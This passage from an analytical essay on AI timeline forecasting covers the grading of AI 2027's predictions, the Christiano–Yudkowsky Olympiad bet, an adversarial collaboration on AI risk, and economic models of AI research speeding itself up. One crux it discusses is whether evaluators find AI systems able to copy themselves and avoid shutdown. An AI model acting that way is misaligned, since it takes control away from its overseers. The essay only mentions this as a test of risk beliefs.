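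Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam compared METR's trend with data on real tasks at OpenAI, and he thinks those data, and similar data from Google, also contradict the AI 2027 forecast. He made little use of Anthropic's data, which he considers less detailed than OpenAI's. The two sides are therefore looking mostly at different companies and different quantities, so both sets of data could be accurate. In April 2025, the speed-up from AI was estimated by judgement alone. There is now some evidence for its size, and a single uncertain estimate was enough to bring Kokotajlo's date forward by about a year or more.

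### Grading the story against events

The story itself contained many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, so a quantity that had moved half as fast as in the story scored 50 per cent. They put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. A note added later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

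These predictions were made in advance and were specific enough to fail, as some did. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was to expect much more public attention to AI than there was. However, they were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the scores. In February, the average was 58 to 66 per cent when they grouped the predictions by category, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. By August they had also removed some older predictions from the calculation.

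Another forecast extends this pace into the future. The scenario takes 1.75 years to get from April 2025 to automated coding at about the beginning of 2027. At 75 per cent of the pace, this would take 2.33 years and end in mid-2027. The calculation assumes that real progress will stay at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, even through the months when AI in the scenario rapidly speeds up its own development.

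The grades test how well the authors foresaw the first year or so of progress, including the growth of computing power and benchmark scores. They provide little evidence about whether growth is exponential or superexponential, because the two differ so little over a year. They also do not test the 8.5-fold speed-up or the jump from automated coding to superintelligence. The required horizon could be tested only after a company had built a system that can do a year's work and found out whether it still needed its programmers.

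## Finding earlier tests and deciding how much weight to give a model

An early event tests a core assumption only if people who accept the assumption and people who reject it give the event different probabilities. Nearly everyone expects next year's models to write better code, so that improvement may impress people without supporting either side.

### The Olympiad wager

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to change the economy smoothly over several years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expects life to go on much as usual until a sudden jump. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event that they would predict differently, but had trouble finding one because both tended to extend existing trends in the short run. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four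 years before the world ends, but these would come too late to be much use.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which top school students from many countries try to solve six problems. They each gave odds that an AI system built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano published the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him, Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

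| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | 8% | 16% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky |
| No gold medal | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in favour of Christiano |

Christiano counted the credit in bits, with one bit for each factor of 2. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. If 16 per cent was exactly right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain on average

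$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

They would have needed about twenty independent wagers like this one before he could expect to gain a factor of 2. They would have learned almost nothing from the most likely result, no medal.

The less likely result happened in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold medal standard on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's account of the conditions: the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students do, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under his post.

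The factor of 2 depends on which of Christiano's numbers we use. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalls saying "<4%" before he looked at past problems and medal cut-offs. Using 4 per cent would make the factor 4. The 8 per cent figure seems fairer, because he gave it when they defined the wager.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Yudkowsky's view of AI. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader called this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because the wager compared a few hours' thought by each of them, and people really want to know whose model of AI is right. Suppose there is an even chance that the two numbers had nothing to do with the wider views, and that in this case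 both views should have given a gold medal 12 per cent. The factor between the views is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 1.4$$

Another reader, whose intuition was that the task would be easier than most people thought, had posted an estimate of 30 per cent. That estimate beats Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1.9, almost as much as his beat Christiano's. A third reader believed that most people working in deep learning would also have gone above 16 per cent. Someone can expect fast progress in mathematics without expecting a sudden jump in everything else, and that view did better than either of the two views in the wager.

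Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30 to 50 per cent. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3. He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems. Writing this down beforehand made it harder for him to explain the result away or for anyone else to make too much of it.

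By 2025 a gold medal was less surprising than when they made the wager. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published before that year's contest, reports that a specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The wager covered all four years together, so anyone who had already given Yudkowsky some credit for the 2024 result should not have applied the full factor of 2 in 2025.

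### A search for events that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a much larger search for early tests, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

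At the start, the median worried participant put the risk at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.10 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent, and many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the change. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

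A little arithmetic shows why such a good question may still bring people no closer. Suppose a worried participant at 25 per cent thinks METR is as likely as not to find these abilities, and would move to 35 per cent if it did and 15 per cent if it did not. On average, then, she expects to stay at 25. A sceptic who gives the discovery only a 10 per cent chance expects her to end up at

$$0.1 \times 35 + 0.9 \times 15 = 17 \text{ per cent}$$

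If the sceptic also thought the discovery had an even chance, he would expect her to stay at 25. Two people who give an event the same probability can't expect it to narrow their disagreement on average, however important they both think it is.

This may partly explain why progress in many AI capabilities, which people discuss constantly, turned out to be a weak crux. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

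The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes came from research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' best ones concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to real demonstrations. One commenter on the report took this reaction as a strong sign that the arguments are weak, because the sceptics had good forecasting records. Another answered that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a long argument, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Both points seem fair to me, and they imply that the sceptics' records are good evidence about ordinary questions but weaker evidence about this one.

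Such stubbornness is common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents. Only about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, while 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that prominent people had made about AI on a podcast, and found that the two sides differed mostly over causes and forecasts rather than morals.

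Most of the institute's questions will have answers by 2030. The institute asks whether we should then trust a group more about 2100 if it was right about 2030, but leaves the question open. The Olympiad wager raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The AI 2027 forecast and its successors assume that AI will speed up AI research by a large factor. The strongest form of the assumption is that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Economists have tried to test this early by measuring the quantities it depends on.

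Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. AI systems could supply almost unlimited labour, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu inferred the answer from how companies responded to prices:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

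$K$ is the computing power a company uses for research, $H$ is its number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can keep research accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ is below 1, that fixed stock limits research however many AI researchers there are.

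The estimate of $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek was 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of chips. The estimate fell to −0.10 under the assumption that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, so that each useful experiment takes more computing power as models grow. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large we assume experiments must be.

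The data were also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

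Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is that of research effort. The second term, $\varepsilon_R$, is the proportional gain in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, $\varepsilon_C$, is the number of points that better algorithms add, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. They assumed that efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, which makes the first term 1. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

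Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining looks safe.

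It is less safe than it looks, because the threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the first term becomes $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. They also expect the benefit of each point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current benefit.

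*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026) considers two kinds of AI progress separately. AI has to become capable of more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will hold up the research. It also has to become more efficient, doing more work with each chip, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread ever more thinly across those tasks. The return to each kind of progress must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

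Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the ranges he chose for the inputs. Almost half of the uncertainty came from one input, the growth of efficiency. No simulation in the slowest fifth for that input produced an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. A good measurement of efficiency would therefore be an unusually informative early test. The capability estimate is less direct than it appears, because it extends METR's time horizons to AI research in general. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is the obstacle Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

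Anthropic's simpler test is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and stayed at that level. METR's estimate of the company's recent speed-up is consistent with a doubling, but either a single large boost or runaway acceleration could explain it. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after subtracting the effect of additional chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

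At least one early test has published odds. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. If growth speeds up that much, the Bayes factor is 2.5 in favour of the experts, and if it doesn't, 1.15 in favour of the superforecasters.

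### Allowing for a wrong model

People often have to act before these results arrive. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the supposition that the calculation is sound. To get a probability that we can use, we also have to consider the case in which it is not:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

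$X$ is the event and $A$ is the claim that the argument or model is sound. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by some date. We think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is sound, and we would give the event a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Our overall estimate is then $0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 10$, or 25 per cent.

Ord and colleagues developed this idea for disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster below $10^{-40}$. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning behind this figure is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the machine is dangerous. The overall risk is then about $10^{-12}$, which is still tiny but $10^{28}$ times the original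 figure, almost entirely because the reasoning might be flawed.

For a model that gives 60 per cent, the table shows how the answer depends on the other two numbers.

| Trust in the model | 5% if it is wrong | 10% if it is wrong | 30% if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 33% |
| 30% | 22% | 25% | 39% |
| 60% | 38% | 40% | 48% |

When trust in a model is low, its forecast affects the answer less than people tend to assume, and less than the fallback does. At 30 per cent trust, raising the model's forecast from 60 to 90 per cent adds 9 points to the answer, while raising the fallback from 10 to 40 per cent adds 21. Yet forecasters seldom mention the fallback, even when they publish long accounts of the model's forecast.

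### Setting the two numbers

Ord and colleagues list three ways an argument can fail: a flaw in the theory, a flaw in how someone modelled the problem, or a mistake in the calculation. The AI 2027 timelines model relied on a disputed assumption of superexponential growth, left out the slower growth of computing power and had a bug in its code. For a similar model, someone might give a 50 per cent chance that the theory holds, 70 per cent that nothing important is missing and 90 per cent that the calculation is sound. If these are independent, the chance that the model is sound in all three respects is $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9$, or about 30 per cent.

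A model's past revisions also help in deciding how much weight to give it. The replacement for the AI 2027 model, eight months later, moved the forecast date by five years, mostly because of better modelling. Readers who saw this would have little reason to trust the next version's date to within a year or two. Early tests can then raise or lower trust in the model. A result that is twice as likely if the model is sound as if it is not would raise that trust from 30 to 46 per cent, and the overall forecast from 25 to 33 per cent.

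A natural source for the fallback forecast is people who don't rely on the model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel that spring. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. Multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, or about 2 per cent a year if we spread it evenly. The AI Futures forecast was a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone slows development.

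Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI might automate its own research well before it could replace every lawyer and teacher. The panel also answered before METR examined Anthropic's data. But these differences probably don't explain a gap of two decades, so someone who respects both groups has to decide how much weight to give each.

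The fallback should be the probability of the event if the model is wrong. The panel's figure is not quite that either, because the experts gave their overall view, which may already include some chance that the model is right. If it does, using their figure as the fallback would count the model twice. A model can also be wrong by predicting too late a date. The Biological Anchors forecast now looks about twenty years too late, so anyone who had considered it aggressive and therefore used a low fallback for an early date would have made the error worse.

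### Changes of mind that people can foresee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, although they had expected AI to improve. He had reacted similarly. He argues that if people can predict that seeing the next system will make them more worried, they should be more worried already.

Probability theory limits how far anyone can expect their own view to rise. Someone who gives a claim a 25 per cent probability should see at most a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching 50 per cent, and someone at 1 per cent should see at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 10 per cent. This is because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later. For the person at 25 per cent, a 60 per cent chance of moving to 50 would alone contribute 30 to that average, which is more than 25.

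A small predictable rise in a risk estimate can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of very advanced AI by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. She puts the overall risk at 4 per cent. Her estimate will probably rise to 5 per cent when the AI arrives, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 4 per cent. She could not reasonably expect it to rise to 20 per cent.

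A reader can check his trust in a model by asking whether he expects that trust to change. If he gives the AI Futures Model 10 per cent trust but is fairly sure that next year's systems will persuade him to give it 40, he should raise the figure now. But if the model's critics also expect impressive systems next year, those systems give him no reason to raise it, now or then. Carlsmith adds that consistency with past estimates is not a virtue in itself, and that someone who discovers an old estimate was badly wrong should say so and change it.

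### Whether to act on such numbers

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a tested theory or rely on judgement. No past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI, and no theory gives a probability for it, so the published probabilities are judgements that look more precise than they are. They also argued that a good record of predicting ordinary events does not show that a forecaster is good at predicting rare ones.

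Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 independent events whose real chance is 0.1 per cent. The probability that none happens is 37 per cent under her estimates and 90 per cent under the real figure. If none happens, the Bayes factor against her estimates is only about 2.5, even though all 100 were ten times too high.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered a similar objection by pointing to the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever rough estimates they have. The paper also responds to the worry that this reasoning would let anyone ban anything by imagining a big enough disaster, saying that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor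 would presumably reply that they distrust those claimed probabilities.

Both sides can be right, depending on the decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups ended with risk estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent. A government can adopt a safety measure that would be worthwhile even at 0.12 per cent, or reject one that would not be worthwhile even at 20 per cent, without settling the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. But if a measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5 per cent, a government that rejects it is acting as though the risk is lower, even if it refuses to use a number.

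People had a similar argument about AI 2027. After finding many faults in its timelines model, titotal objected to people basing important life decisions on it and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Someone who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticisms but replied that carrying on as usual is also a bet, based on an unstated model that nobody has checked. For some choices, there may be no plan that works well whether advanced AI arrives soon or much later. Someone who expects it within a few years might take a government job at once, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade becoming an expert.

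The averaging formula can show how much weight a model must get to justify a choice like this. Suppose taking the job now is worth 10 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, while becoming an expert is worth 2 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. Taking the job is better only if the chance of early AI is above 43 per cent. If the model gives 60 per cent and her fallback estimate is 10 per cent, she would have to give the model a weight of about 66 per cent, which the evidence for current models hardly justifies. But if taking the job would be worth 30 in the early case, because so few people would be ready, the chance has to exceed only 18 per cent, and a weight of about 15 per cent is enough.
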